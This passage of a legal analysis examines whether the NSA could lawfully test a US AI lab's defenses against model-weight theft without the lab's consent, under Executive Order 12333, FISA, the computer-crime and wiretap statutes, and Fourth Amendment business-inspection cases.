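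The NSA could run such a test if the lab's management knew. Telling one executive officer is normally enough, and the NSA must record that officer's name and title. The test is worth running because the rest of the staff don't have to know about it. If the officer is also secretly working for the NSA, the manual requires that someone else at the company know as well, unless the officer is its most senior official.

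The procedures do not allow undisclosed participation in an organization in order to collect information on US persons' domestic activities, or to collect foreign intelligence in the United States from or about a US person. But these limits apply only to participation. A tester who calls the lab's help desk pretending to be a supplier probably isn't participating in the organization, so section 2.9 may not apply, though other laws on deception and computer access still could.

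The NSA could not hire someone else to do what it may not do itself. Section 2.12 bars intelligence agencies from taking part in activities that the order forbids, or asking any person to undertake them. That would rule out asking a private security firm or a friendly foreign agency to break into an unwilling lab. Under the signals intelligence annex, if the NSA gives a foreign partner money or equipment to collect signals on a particular US person, the rules apply as though the NSA had done the collecting.

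Section 2.4(b) does not bar the FBI from searching, and the manual lets the NSA request an FBI search for a foreign intelligence or counterintelligence purpose. The search must satisfy the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and may not be aimed at a US person's domestic activities. A general check of the lab's security would be unlikely to meet these conditions.

### The dispute over companies with foreign ties

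In 2014, The Intercept reported on records about Executive Order 12333 that the government released after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a Yale Law School clinic sued for them. It reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency could collect information about US persons in 16 categories, including commercial organizations "believed to have some relationship with foreign organizations or persons". The Intercept pointed out that this might describe any company with foreign shareholders, subsidiaries or even employees. Most large AI companies have foreign customers, and many have foreign investors or staff, so they might fall into this category.

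The manual that binds the NSA today contains similar words. It allows the agency to collect foreign intelligence about a corporation that the agency reasonably believes has "some relationship" with a foreign power, organization or person. The example lab sells its models over the internet, so it surely has foreign customers and would fall within this category if the words are read literally.

The released papers included a 2013 NSA factsheet stating that the agency conducted most of its signals intelligence solely under Executive Order 12333. The ACLU argued that programs run under the order escaped nearly all oversight by Congress and the courts because the executive branch both wrote the order and carried it out. The papers also included a 2004 Defense Intelligence Agency handbook, which critics faulted for distinguishing "gathering" information from "collecting" it. Under this distinction,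 an agency could take in a great deal of information about Americans before the rules on collection applied.

Defenders of the order point to its approval requirements. The Daily Signal's *What Guides the US Intelligence Community* (2016) stressed that collection on a US person needs a national security reason and must pass stringent approval and oversight. It overstated the limits by saying that the order does not authorize electronic surveillance of US persons, because section 2.5 lets the Attorney General approve it in some cases. In *The NSA’s New SIGINT Annex*, Kris (2021) defended the newer signals intelligence rules more carefully, accepting that people could misuse them and that informed observers could disagree about the balance between privacy and security, but finding no radical departure from a commitment to intelligence under law. Kris's view is informed but not detached, because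 Kris had served on an NSA advisory panel and had consulted NSA officials on the paper's accuracy.

The 2016 manual requires both a foreign relationship and information that is itself foreign intelligence. Collection inside the United States must meet further conditions unless the information is public or its source knows that it is going to the Defense Department. The intelligence must be significant and unavailable in either of those ways, the NSA's director or a single delegate must approve the method, and the aim cannot be to learn about a US person's domestic activities. The manual also resolves most of the "gathering" problem by counting information as collected when it is received, though an exception remains for material that staff only view.

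The critics seem right that the category covers far too many companies, but that doesn't mean the NSA may collect everything about them. If a foreign government's fund invests in an AI lab, the NSA might collect information about what that government hopes to get from the deal, and could learn a good deal about the lab's board in doing so. The lab's server configurations would still not be foreign intelligence. Even the broad reading therefore gives the NSA more room to monitor the lab's foreign relationships than to test its security.

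### How much the lab can rely on the order

The order binds NSA staff, but under section 3.7(c) the lab cannot enforce it in court. The manual and its annex contain the same limit. Questions about the manual's meaning go first to the NSA's lawyers and then, if necessary, to Defense Department officials. The department's general counsel must consult the Justice Department about novel or significant interpretations. Congress is the main outside check in the order. Agencies must make new procedures available to the House and Senate intelligence committees and cooperate with congressional oversight.

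Violations of the NSA's rules could be hard to discover. EPIC quotes Steven Aftergood, a member of its advisory board: "If they deviated from their own rules, how would it be discovered?" An unauthorized test would be particularly hard to trace to the agency. Lab staff who noticed the intruder would probably blame a foreign government, especially if the NSA imitated one well.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency in the executive branch, lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. Even with a full board, testing an AI company's defenses against foreign theft would normally fall outside its statutory job, which is to review measures against terrorism.

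Officials can also make exceptions to the manual. The Secretary of Defense considers them, and the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division must approve them. If a grave or immediate threat to national security leaves no time for that, the NSA's director can approve an exception and notify the others afterward. A director might do so on learning that a foreign service was about to steal an AI model. Such an exception would still have to comply with the Constitution and the law. It also should not override the ban in section 2.4(b), because that ban comes from the president's order, which the manual implements.

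Presidents can amend the order but seldom have. The White House text lists amendments in 2003, 2004 and 2008, and none since, which suggests that Part 2 is more stable than its legal rank implies. The rules under it also change slowly. More than 30 years passed between major versions of the signals intelligence annex, and Kris notes that agencies sometimes finish documents this complex only when a change of administration forces them to.

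These rules usually change slowly, but that does not legally protect the labs. A president who wanted the NSA to test unwilling labs could sign an amendment adding a third exception to section 2.4(b) and order new procedures to match. A lab could not use the old order to challenge that change and would have to rely on the federal wiretap and computer-crime statutes and the Fourth Amendment.

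## Surveillance and computer-crime statutes

Four federal statutes on surveillance and hacking matter most for the example lab: the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Wiretap Act and the Stored Communications Act. If NSA testers went ahead after the lab refused, the most intrusive stages of testing would risk violating at least one of these statutes. Judges can issue orders under three of the four, but not to check a company's security.

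### How FISA defines surveillance and searches

FISA regulates electronic surveillance and physical searches for foreign intelligence inside the United States. Both terms have technical meanings, and Executive Order 12333 has its own definition of electronic surveillance, which does not affect the statute. Section 1801(f), in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the official text of the national security laws, covers four kinds of electronic surveillance:

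1. Acquiring the contents of a wire or radio communication by deliberately targeting a particular, known US person who is in the United States.
2. Acquiring, inside the United States, the contents of a wire communication to or from someone in the country, without the consent of any party to it.
3. Deliberately acquiring the contents of a radio communication whose sender and intended recipients are all in the United States.
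4. Installing or using a surveillance device in the United States to monitor for information that does not come from a wire or radio communication.

All but the second apply only where someone has a reasonable expectation of privacy and the police would need a warrant. "Contents" includes the identity of the parties and even the fact that they communicated. A message is a "wire communication" only while a common carrier's line is carrying it. An email qualifies while it crosses a phone company's fiber, but may not while it passes between two machines in the lab's own building.

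Congress added physical searches to FISA in 1994. Section 1821(5) defines a physical search as a physical intrusion into premises or property in the United States that is meant to result in the seizure, copying, inspection or alteration of information or property. The definition applies only where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy and law enforcement would need a warrant. It excludes anything that counts as electronic surveillance under FISA.

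If the lab had refused the test, its five stages would probably fall under these definitions as follows.

| Stage | Electronic surveillance | Physical search |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents | No | Only if agents go into the lab's offices or files to get them |
| Scanning from outside | Normally no | Normally no |
| Deceiving an employee | Not the conversation itself, but yes if the tester leaves a listening device or keystroke recorder behind | Only if the tester uses the open door to look around |
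| Entering a server | Yes, if testers capture live traffic or leave monitoring software | Very likely, if they look at stored files |
| Copying the weights | Usually no | Very likely |

Scanning servers and deceiving employees mostly fall outside the surveillance statutes because the tester is a party to the communication. A scanner sends a request to a server and reads the reply, and there is little privacy in replies that the server sends to anyone. Likewise, an employee who tells a caller a password has chosen to share it with that caller, even if the caller lied.

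Entering a server over the internet fits the definition less obviously, since nobody physically enters the property. But the definition expressly includes examining "the interior of property by technical means", which fairly describes reading a server's disks remotely. The line between a search and surveillance is also blurred. Copying a file once looks like a search, while leaving a program on the server to report what staff type looks like monitoring with a device. The distinction matters because FISA's penalties for the two differ.

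The last stage would change without the lab's cooperation. There would be no dummy file in place, so the testers would have to copy the real weights or plant their own file. Planting a file would alter the lab's property, which the definition also covers.

### Why no judge could approve the test

A government agency that wants to do these things without consent normally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose federal judges hear government applications in secret. Under section 1805, the Attorney General must approve the application, and the judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and that such a power or agent is using, or is about to use, each place under surveillance. Orders for physical searches likewise cover only the property of a foreign power or its agent.

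The example lab is neither a foreign power nor an agent of one. It could be a foreign power only if a foreign government directed and controlled it. It could be an agent only if it knowingly spied or committed sabotage or terrorism for a foreign power, knowingly helped someone who did, or met one of a few similar tests. Carelessness, such as ignoring warnings about passwords, isn't knowing help, even if it makes a spy's work easier. The rules on weapons proliferation don't apply to US persons, so they don't cover the lab even if officials regard a powerful model as a kind of weapon.

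The government's best argument would start from FISA's definition of foreign intelligence information, which includes information necessary to protect the country against clandestine intelligence activities by a foreign power. A list of the lab's weak points arguably fits this definition, and fits it better than it fits the one in Executive Order 12333. But that would not make the lab a lawful target, because the definition only covers what information the government may seek.

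The argument could also hurt officials who use it to justify breaking into the server. An unauthorized physical search is a crime under FISA only if its purpose is to obtain foreign intelligence information, so by claiming that purpose they would be conceding part of the case against them.

The exceptions to the court-order requirement are also narrow. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance for up to seven days before a judge rules, but only if the facts would support an ordinary order. After Congress declares war, the president can authorize surveillance and searches for foreign intelligence without a court order for 15 days. This wartime exception does not depend on who the target is, so it might cover a US AI lab, though the Constitution would still apply.

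If foreign hackers had already broken into an AI lab's servers, a judge could find that a foreign power was using those servers and approve surveillance of the hackers on them. The order could require the lab and its cloud provider to give technical help. The NSA might learn exactly how the hackers got in, but it could not use the order to test other ways of breaking in.

### A suspected spy on the lab's staff

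FISA is much more useful against an individual. Suppose an engineer at the lab, a US citizen, appears to be copying model weights for a foreign intelligence service. The government would need probable cause that the engineer is knowingly and secretly gathering intelligence for a foreign power, in a way that involves or may involve a crime. Co-authoring papers with Chinese colleagues would not be enough, because a judge may not treat a US person as a foreign agent solely for activities that the First Amendment protects.

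The standard is lower for an engineer who is not a US person. It can be enough that the engineer acts for a foreign power that spies in the United States, and that the circumstances suggest the engineer may take part in the spying. An order can last up to 90 days against a US person and up to a year against a foreign agent who is not a US person. The judge can direct the lab to help secretly, at the government's expense, and nobody can sue the lab for complying.

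Such an operation would reveal something about the lab's security. If the engineer moved a huge file out of the building without setting off an alarm, investigators would learn that the alarm didn't work. They must follow court-approved procedures that limit what they keep and share about US persons who have not consented, including the lab. They could probably share information about the alarm failure if it helped others understand the theft. However, the order covers the engineer's communications and the places the engineer uses, and investigators could not use their presence there to conduct a general inspection.

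### The exception for testing equipment

Section 1805(g), "Testing of electronic equipment", allows government staff to conduct some electronic surveillance without a court order to test what electronic equipment can do, find unauthorized surveillance equipment, or train intelligence personnel. An NSA team that tested a lab's defenses might try to describe its work as equipment testing or training.

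The exception does not fit red teaming, mainly because the surveillance must not target the communications of any particular person. FISA counts a corporation as a person, and a red team chooses which company to test in advance. The exception suits engineers who tune a new receiver and pick up whatever is on the air.

The exception also applies only if asking for consent would be unreasonable, as it would be with thousands of unknown people whose signals a receiver might catch. The testers can simply ask the lab, and a refusal would not make asking unreasonable. In an equipment test, only test personnel may see the contents of any communications, and they must destroy them by the time the test ends. Trainers may not keep or share any contents. The exception covers only electronic surveillance, so it would not excuse a search of the lab's stored files.

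The wording is loose enough to argue that a firewall is "electronic equipment" and that the NSA would be testing its capability, but the ban on targeting still applies.

Finding unauthorized surveillance equipment comes closer to defending a company and resembles the sweeps for hidden listening devices that the Defense Department manual allows. NSA staff could use what they learned only to enforce certain communications laws or to protect information from unauthorized surveillance. The search would give them little evidence about whether a different attacker could get in.

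### Section 702 and its limits

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress passed in 2008, allowed surveillance inside the United States without a separate court order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote procedures and certified them to the surveillance court, which could approve them for up to a year. The government could then direct US communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, reports an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

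The program could help protect the lab indirectly, for instance by collecting the messages of a hacker abroad who uses a US email service to plan a theft. But it does not cover the lab's own security, because the government may not deliberately target anyone in the United States or any US person elsewhere. The government also may not target a foreigner to get at a particular person in the United States.

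A directive to a provider does not change this. It can require the help necessary to collect a target's communications, which might mean connecting government equipment or explaining where the provider stores a customer's messages. NSA engineers would learn a little about the provider's systems in the process, but they would have no right to test the security of those systems.

The cloud provider could almost certainly receive a directive, because the definition of an electronic communication service provider has long included companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. The lab has a good chance of qualifying on the same ground, since its computers process text that customers send over the internet.

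In April 2024, Congress removed most of the remaining doubt about whether AI companies must help with surveillance of foreigners. It extended the duty to any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or that may do so. The version on govinfo excludes businesses that serve primarily as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants. An AI company is none of these, and its servers hold customers' messages. Even a firm that only rented floor space to an AI lab for its machines might be covered if it had access to them. The change did not give the government power to inspect any of these companies.

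### What Congress did in 2026

The program was due to expire on April 20, 2026. House Republican leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month renewal that President Trump wanted, as Michigan Public (2026) reported, and Congress extended the program only to April 30. The House then passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up, according to The Washington Times (2026). Congress instead approved a second short extension, to June 12, which passed the House 261 to 111, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reported.

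That spring, Trump also chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political ally, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) linked the choice to a collapse in Democratic support for the law. Some Republicans were uneasy too. McDaniel (2026) quoted John Thune, the Senate majority leader, warning against a "weaponized" intelligence director. Further attempts to extend the law failed in both chambers, and all of FISA's Title VII, including Section 702, lapsed on June 12.

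The surveillance continued because, under the transition rules, orders and directives in force on June 12 remain valid until they expire. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gives March 17, 2026 as the date of the court's last approval, so collection can continue until March 2027. A provider that refuses to comply still risks contempt of court. The surveillance court upheld a similar arrangement in 2008, when Yahoo refused a directive issued under an earlier law that had expired. It is less clear what happens to a company that had no directive on June 12, because the transition rules protect directives the government had already issued.

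In November, supporters tried to restore the program before the new Congress took office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Critics want to require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. By December 4, Congress had not renewed the law. If nothing changes before the March expiry, the government will generally need an individual order, based on probable cause, for each target.

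The lapse matters more for the lab's staff abroad than for its servers in the United States. Title VII also required the government to get a court order before targeting US persons overseas for foreign intelligence. If an engineer from the lab now moves to London, the main remaining safeguard seems to be the Attorney General's approval under section 2.5 of Executive Order 12333, with no judge involved.

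### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030, makes it a crime to get information from a computer by accessing it without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Damaging a computer by sending it harmful code is a separate offense. The act covers any computer used in interstate commerce, which includes all of the lab's servers. Unlike FISA's offense of unlawful search, the act applies no matter what the intruder hopes to learn.

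If a lab did not consent, entering its server and copying the weights would plainly be violations unless an exception applied. Logging in with a password obtained by lying to an employee counts as computer access, though the lie itself does not. Ordinary scanning is probably lawful. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the federal appeals court that covers California reasoned that the ban on access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to websites that are open to everyone. A scan that crashed a server could still violate the rules on damage.

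The relevant exception for the NSA is section 1030(f), under which the act does not prohibit "any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a US law enforcement or intelligence agency. On its face, this could cover everything the red team wants to do, because the NSA is an intelligence agency and "protective" describes a security test well.

But an exception for authorized activity does not authorize anything. A law that exempts police cars from the speed limit does not let an officer enter the house at the end of the road. The NSA would first have to find permission for the test somewhere else, and only then would section 1030(f) protect its staff from prosecution under this act. Otherwise the reasoning would go in a circle, with the test lawful because the exception covered it and the exception covering it because it was lawful. (When the FBI has entered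 infected computers to disable malicious software, it has relied on search warrants.)

Section 1030(f) requires lawful authorization but does not specify that it must come from a statute, whereas FISA's criminal ban on unlawful searches exempts only those authorized by statute. A government lawyer could reasonably argue that this difference is deliberate and that a presidential order assigning the test to the NSA would be enough under section 1030(f).

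That argument fails under the present rules because Executive Order 12333 bars the procedures from authorizing the NSA to search a US company without consent. If a president removed the ban, the argument would be stronger, but the search would still have to be "lawfully" authorized. An order cannot lawfully authorize a search that the Fourth Amendment forbids, so most of the dispute would then be about the Constitution. Even if the section 1030(f) argument succeeded completely, the other statutes would still apply.

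### The Wiretap Act and the Stored Communications Act

The Wiretap Act protects communications in transit. Its main criminal provision, 18 U.S.C. 2511, makes it a crime to deliberately intercept a phone call, a spoken conversation or an electronic message, punishable by up to five years in prison. Testers who entered the lab's network and recorded passing traffic would be intercepting messages, including some between people who do not know about the test.

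Section 2511(2)(c) lets officials intercept a communication if they are a party to it or if one party agreed beforehand. A tester may therefore record their own call with an employee they are deceiving. The clause does not cover a conversation between two engineers unless one of them has agreed. The lab's management can consent only for messages to which the lab itself is a party.

Section 2511(2)(i), on computer trespassers, is useful to a company that has an intruder. Officials may intercept the communications of someone who has broken into a computer if four conditions hold:

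- The owner or operator of the computer authorizes the interception.
- The officials are lawfully engaged in an investigation.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the contents will be relevant to it.
- They intercept only communications to or from the trespasser.

FISA includes the same exclusion in its definition of the second kind of electronic surveillance. If the lab found a foreign hacker on its servers, it could invite investigators to watch the hacker without a wiretap order.

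The clause allows officials to monitor a trespasser but does not authorize them to trespass. If an NSA team broke in against the lab's wishes, the team would be the trespasser and the lab would be entitled to call for help. The clause would not cover a test the lab had permitted either, because a tester with permission to enter is not a trespasser and a routine exercise is not an investigation. The testers would instead need consent from a party to each communication they monitored.

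The Stored Communications Act makes it an offense, under 18 U.S.C. 2701, to enter a communications service without authorization and obtain a message in electronic storage there. Unlike the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, it has no general exception for intelligence agencies. The company that provides the service can authorize access, so the lab could let testers into a mail system it runs itself. If its staff use another company's mail service, that company is the provider.

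This protection has two gaps. "Electronic storage" means temporary storage on the way to delivery, or backup copies, and courts disagree about how far it covers messages the recipient has already opened. Old chatbot conversations in the lab's database might fall outside this definition. Model weights stored on a disk also fall outside it, because they are not a message to anyone. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is therefore the main law protecting the weights, which are the lab's most valuable file.

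Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act also generally bars companies that serve the public from voluntarily giving the contents of customers' communications to others, including the government. The lab probably counts as such a company because it processes what customers type. Exceptions include cases where the customer agrees or where disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's rights or property. A security test arguably protects those rights or property, but it would be hard to show that testers need to read real conversations when the lab could set up accounts with invented ones. Customers can sue a company that discloses their communications unlawfully.

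Court orders under these two acts would not make a compulsory test lawful. A judge may approve a wiretap to investigate certain serious crimes, and investigators can use a warrant to get stored messages as evidence. Poor security at an AI company is not in itself a crime, so there would be no crime to investigate.

### Penalties and the exclusivity rule

Since April 2024, an official who deliberately conducts unauthorized electronic surveillance has faced up to ten years in prison, twice the earlier maximum. Section 1809, as published on govinfo, applies whether or not the official was looking for foreign intelligence. It exempts surveillance that FISA, the Wiretap Act or the Stored Communications Act authorizes, but calling the operation a security test would be no defense.

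The lab could also sue the people responsible. A US person can recover at least $10,000, or $1,000 for each day of violation if that is more, plus punitive damages and legal costs. Thirty days of illegal monitoring would give the lab at least $30,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. But anyone else whose communications the NSA had monitored could also sue. If a thousand American customers each won the $10,000 minimum, damages would total $10 million.

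Winning such a case would be difficult. In *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Obama* (2012), the appeals court that covers California held that this part of FISA does not allow damages suits against the government, leaving only individual officials to sue. The lab would also have to discover the surveillance and prove it. A criminal case would normally depend on the Justice Department, whose leaders might have approved the operation. These penalties probably work mostly by making NSA lawyers and staff unwilling to take part.

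An unlawful physical search carries a maximum of five years in prison and minimum damages of $1,000 or $100 a day, whichever is greater. Congress limited the offense to searches for foreign intelligence, according to govinfo.

Under the exclusivity rule, section 1812, the government may conduct electronic surveillance or intercept domestic communications only under FISA, the Wiretap Act, the Stored Communications Act and the law on recording dialing and routing data. Congress can add another source of authority only by expressly authorizing the surveillance, so a general statute telling the NSA to improve the nation's cybersecurity would not permit the agency to monitor the lab's traffic. Congress passed the rule in 2008, after the George W. Bush administration had argued that a general authorization to use military force allowed the NSA to wiretap without court orders.

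The rule also binds the president, unless a court accepts that the Constitution gives the president a surveillance power that Congress cannot limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley sent a letter on June 6, 2026, as the law was about to lapse, urging the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to authorize surveillance that would fill the gap. Such an order could direct collection abroad that FISA does not regulate, but it could not by itself legalize the kinds of electronic surveillance that section 1801(f) covers.

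Section 1812 does not mention physical searches. An NSA team that entered the lab's server only to test its security, and captured no communications, could therefore fall outside both the exclusivity rule and FISA's criminal penalties. The lab's case against that team would rest mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Fourth Amendment.

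## The Fourth Amendment and compulsory inspection of businesses

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes, so it would limit an NSA test of the example lab even if no surveillance or hacking statute applied. It would also limit any future law that made security tests compulsory.

An inspection can be a search even if officials suspect nobody of a crime. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), a business owner refused to let a fire inspector into a locked warehouse. The inspector was on a routine citywide canvass and had no warrant and no reason to think the building violated the fire code. A local court convicted the owner and imposed a suspended $100 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that officials need a warrant procedure to compel entry to the non-public parts of a business, whether by force or by prosecuting an owner who refuses.

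None of the main business-inspection cases involved a computer network, but a court would very likely treat reading a server's disks without permission as a search, even if the tester did it remotely. Although the lab rents its servers, it decides who may open the files on them.

The less intrusive stages of the test are easier to justify. In *See*, the Court compared inspections to administrative subpoenas, which are written demands for records that an agency can issue without a judge. A subpoena must be relevant, specific and limited in scope, and the company must be able to challenge it in court before facing a penalty. An agency with subpoena power over the lab could therefore demand its security policies without a warrant. Scanning from outside probably needs no warrant either, because the Court accepted in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) that an inspector may observe whatever the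 public can observe.

### When an ordinary business can insist on a warrant

*Barlow's* began in September 1975, when a federal workplace safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. Its president, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector into the working areas without a warrant, and refused again after a federal court ordered the firm to cooperate. The law behind the visit let inspectors enter almost any workplace in the country. The Supreme Court held that Congress could not authorize such inspections without a warrant or its equivalent.

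The government had argued that employers would use the delay to hide hazards. The Court expected most owners to consent. The Court said that when one refused, the inspector could get a warrant *ex parte* (from a judge who hears only the government's side) and return unannounced.

These administrative warrants are much easier to get than criminal ones. An agency can get one by showing that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how an industry's workers are spread across an area and how often the agency wants to inspect. It doesn't have to show that the business is probably breaking a rule. Justice Clark, dissenting in *See*, had called these "paper warrants" that a willing magistrate would rubber-stamp. The majority in *Barlow's* thought they were useful because the owner can see from the warrant what the inspectors may look at, and because officials in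 the field can't choose targets as they please.

Officials can also act without a warrant in an emergency. This exception might justify some kind of immediate entry if a thief were copying the lab's weights, but it would not justify a test the NSA had planned for weeks.

### The exception for closely regulated businesses

Businesses in a few industries have less Fourth Amendment protection. The U.S. Supreme Court case *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a police inspection of Joseph Burger's Brooklyn junkyard, where he took cars apart for their parts. State law required such businesses to register, keep a record of vehicles and parts, and let the police inspect both the record and the stock. Burger had neither a license nor the record. The officers checked serial numbers in the yard against a police computer and found stolen vehicles.

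The Court upheld the search because the junkyard was a "closely regulated" business, whose owner should expect inspections. It set three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant:

1. The government must have a substantial interest behind the rules that the inspection enforces.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make those rules work.
3. The inspection program must be certain and regular enough to replace a warrant. The law must tell owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

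The inspectors were police officers who could also make arrests, but that did not make the inspection unconstitutional. By the same reasoning, using NSA staff would not in itself make an inspection of the lab unconstitutional.

The mining law at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) is a fuller example of a program that meets these conditions. Congress required inspectors to check every underground mine against published safety standards at least four times a year, and every surface mine at least twice. It banned advance notice because mine operators could easily hide many hazards. Even so, when a quarry company's president stopped an inspection after about an hour, the government's remedy was to sue for an injunction.

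Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Burger*, warned that if a junkyard counted as closely regulated, few businesses would escape that label. The Supreme Court addressed that worry in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four. It held that, without consent, an emergency or something similar, a business must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it is penalized for refusing.

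The majority in *Patel* also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated. It noted that in 45 years the Court had put only four industries in that class: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels needed licenses and had to meet sanitary standards, but if ordinary rules like these were enough, almost any business would qualify. Little wrote in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, on the day of the decision, that it appeared to narrow the exception for closely regulated businesses. Lower courts had applied the exception more broadly. Several appeals courts have used it for food and drug inspections, according to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials.

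### Whether frontier AI belongs in that class

Frontier AI almost certainly isn't a closely regulated industry today. Even if the administration can use the voluntary framework for model evaluations to delay a release, that pressure gives a company no notice that inspectors will regularly enter its servers, or of what they may examine there. Rules that only required developers to publish safety plans or report incidents would not be enough either, because they would resemble the hotels' record-keeping duties more than the mine safety code.

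A statute could probably subject AI companies to warrantless inspection, even though the industry is new. In *Dewey*, the Court said it would be absurd to exempt a dangerous new industry from such inspection only because its regulation was recent. The Court's example was nuclear power, whose plants now undergo mock attacks to test their security.

The harder question is whether training AI models is dangerous in the relevant sense. The majority in *Patel* distinguished hotels from the four recognized industries because nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A lab could argue that most of its work is ordinary software development and that the danger comes from thieves. But the danger in *Burger* also came from thieves, since New York regulated junkyards because they were the main market for stolen cars. If Congress found, on good evidence,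 that a stolen model could help a foreign state attack power grids or banks, a court would probably consider that a greater risk than a junkyard poses.

Congress could not make AI labs a closely regulated industry just by creating a power to inspect them. Brennan had called it "obvious bootstrapping" to cite inspections as proof that an industry is closely regulated, and the majority in *Patel* noted approvingly that Los Angeles had not tried that argument. The law would need real security standards for the inspectors to enforce. Requiring labs to waive their Fourth Amendment rights to get a license is also risky. In a later case summarized by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, an appeals court revived a claim that a state licensing law unlawfully required businesses to waive those rights.

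Even with such a law, the three conditions from *Burger* would apply. The government's interest in keeping weights from foreign spies is plainly substantial. The need for warrantless inspections is more doubtful. With advance notice, a lab could change a weak password in minutes, but it couldn't quickly rebuild a badly designed network. There are also few frontier developers, so getting a warrant for each inspection would be a small burden compared with getting one for each of the 85,000 commercial and industrial fire inspections that Seattle carried out in 1965. Whether the law met the third condition would depend on its drafting. A law requiring two inspections a year of listed systems at every lab above a certain size might pass, but one that let the NSA director test any lab at any time would probably fail.

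### What an administrative warrant could authorize

Congress could avoid most of this dispute by requiring a warrant. Under *Barlow's*, a judge could approve a test of the example lab without evidence of poor security if the lab had been selected under a neutral plan. The judge would also have to find that a statute authorized the inspection. That requirement is the main obstacle at present, although officials might point to the inspection powers in the Defense Production Act.

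The warrant would have to define the test's scope, for example by naming the servers that hold the weights and excluding customers' conversations. The warrant would not automatically make every method lawful. Recording live messages would still need a basis in the wiretap laws, and permission to enter a server does not obviously include permission to trick an employee into giving up a password.

### Surprise and the right to prior review

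*Patel* gives a business the right to object before an inspection, which seems to conflict with red team exercises because they are most informative when the defenders don't know they are coming. But the majority said that officers could still conduct surprise inspections with an *ex parte* warrant, and that a business needs only the opportunity for review, which few would use.

An attack over the internet would still go beyond anything in these cases. The owners in *See*, *Barlow's*, *Dewey* and *Burger* all knew that officials were there and what they wanted, so each had a chance to refuse, which a lab under a secret attack would not have. A law that only punished refusal would not solve this problem. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Congress had broad power to design inspections of liquor dealers but disapproved the search, because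 the law penalized owners who refused entry and did not authorize agents to enter anyway without a warrant.

One workable design would notify the company's leadership of a test but not its staff. The government could tell the lab's chief executive that a test will take place at some point in the next six months, and describe its limits. The lab would then have a few weeks to object before a judge. If it lost or did not object, the testers could choose the day, and the security team would learn of the test only afterward. Congress could punish executives who warned their staff, as the law in *Barlow's* punished people who gave advance notice of a workplace inspection. The lab might strengthen its defenses during those six months, which would be a good result.

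The alternative is to get a warrant without telling anyone at the lab. In *See*, the Court left open whether officials could obtain a warrant before an owner had refused them, and said the answer would vary with the type of regulation. *Patel* makes this approach more plausible, but it is still legally riskier because the judge would hear only the government's view of what might go wrong. Nobody from the lab could explain, for example, that a test might crash a service its customers rely on. The lab's security staff might also shut down that service if they mistook the test for a real attack.

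### The foreign-intelligence argument

The government could argue that it needs no warrant because the test is meant to defeat foreign spies. The Supreme Court considered a related claim in 1972, in *United States v. United States District Court*, usually called *Keith*. Prosecutors had charged three people with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The Attorney General had approved wiretaps without going to a judge, citing the need to protect the country from domestic organizations that wanted to attack the government.

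In *Keith*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that surveillance for domestic security requires a warrant. It rejected the government's arguments that such matters were too complex for judges and that warrant applications would lead to leaks. An NSA lawyer would probably make both arguments about testing an AI lab. But the Court expressly gave no opinion on the activities of foreign powers or their agents, so *Keith* does not settle a case involving a foreign threat and an American company.

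A later appeals court decision, *Zweibon v. Mitchell* (1975), helps the lab. Officials had wiretapped the Jewish Defense League, whose actions against Soviet sites in the United States risked retaliation against Americans in Moscow. The court held that the officials needed a warrant despite these foreign consequences, because the league was a domestic organization that was neither an agent of a foreign power nor working with one. The lab has an even weaker connection to foreign powers, since it is only their target.

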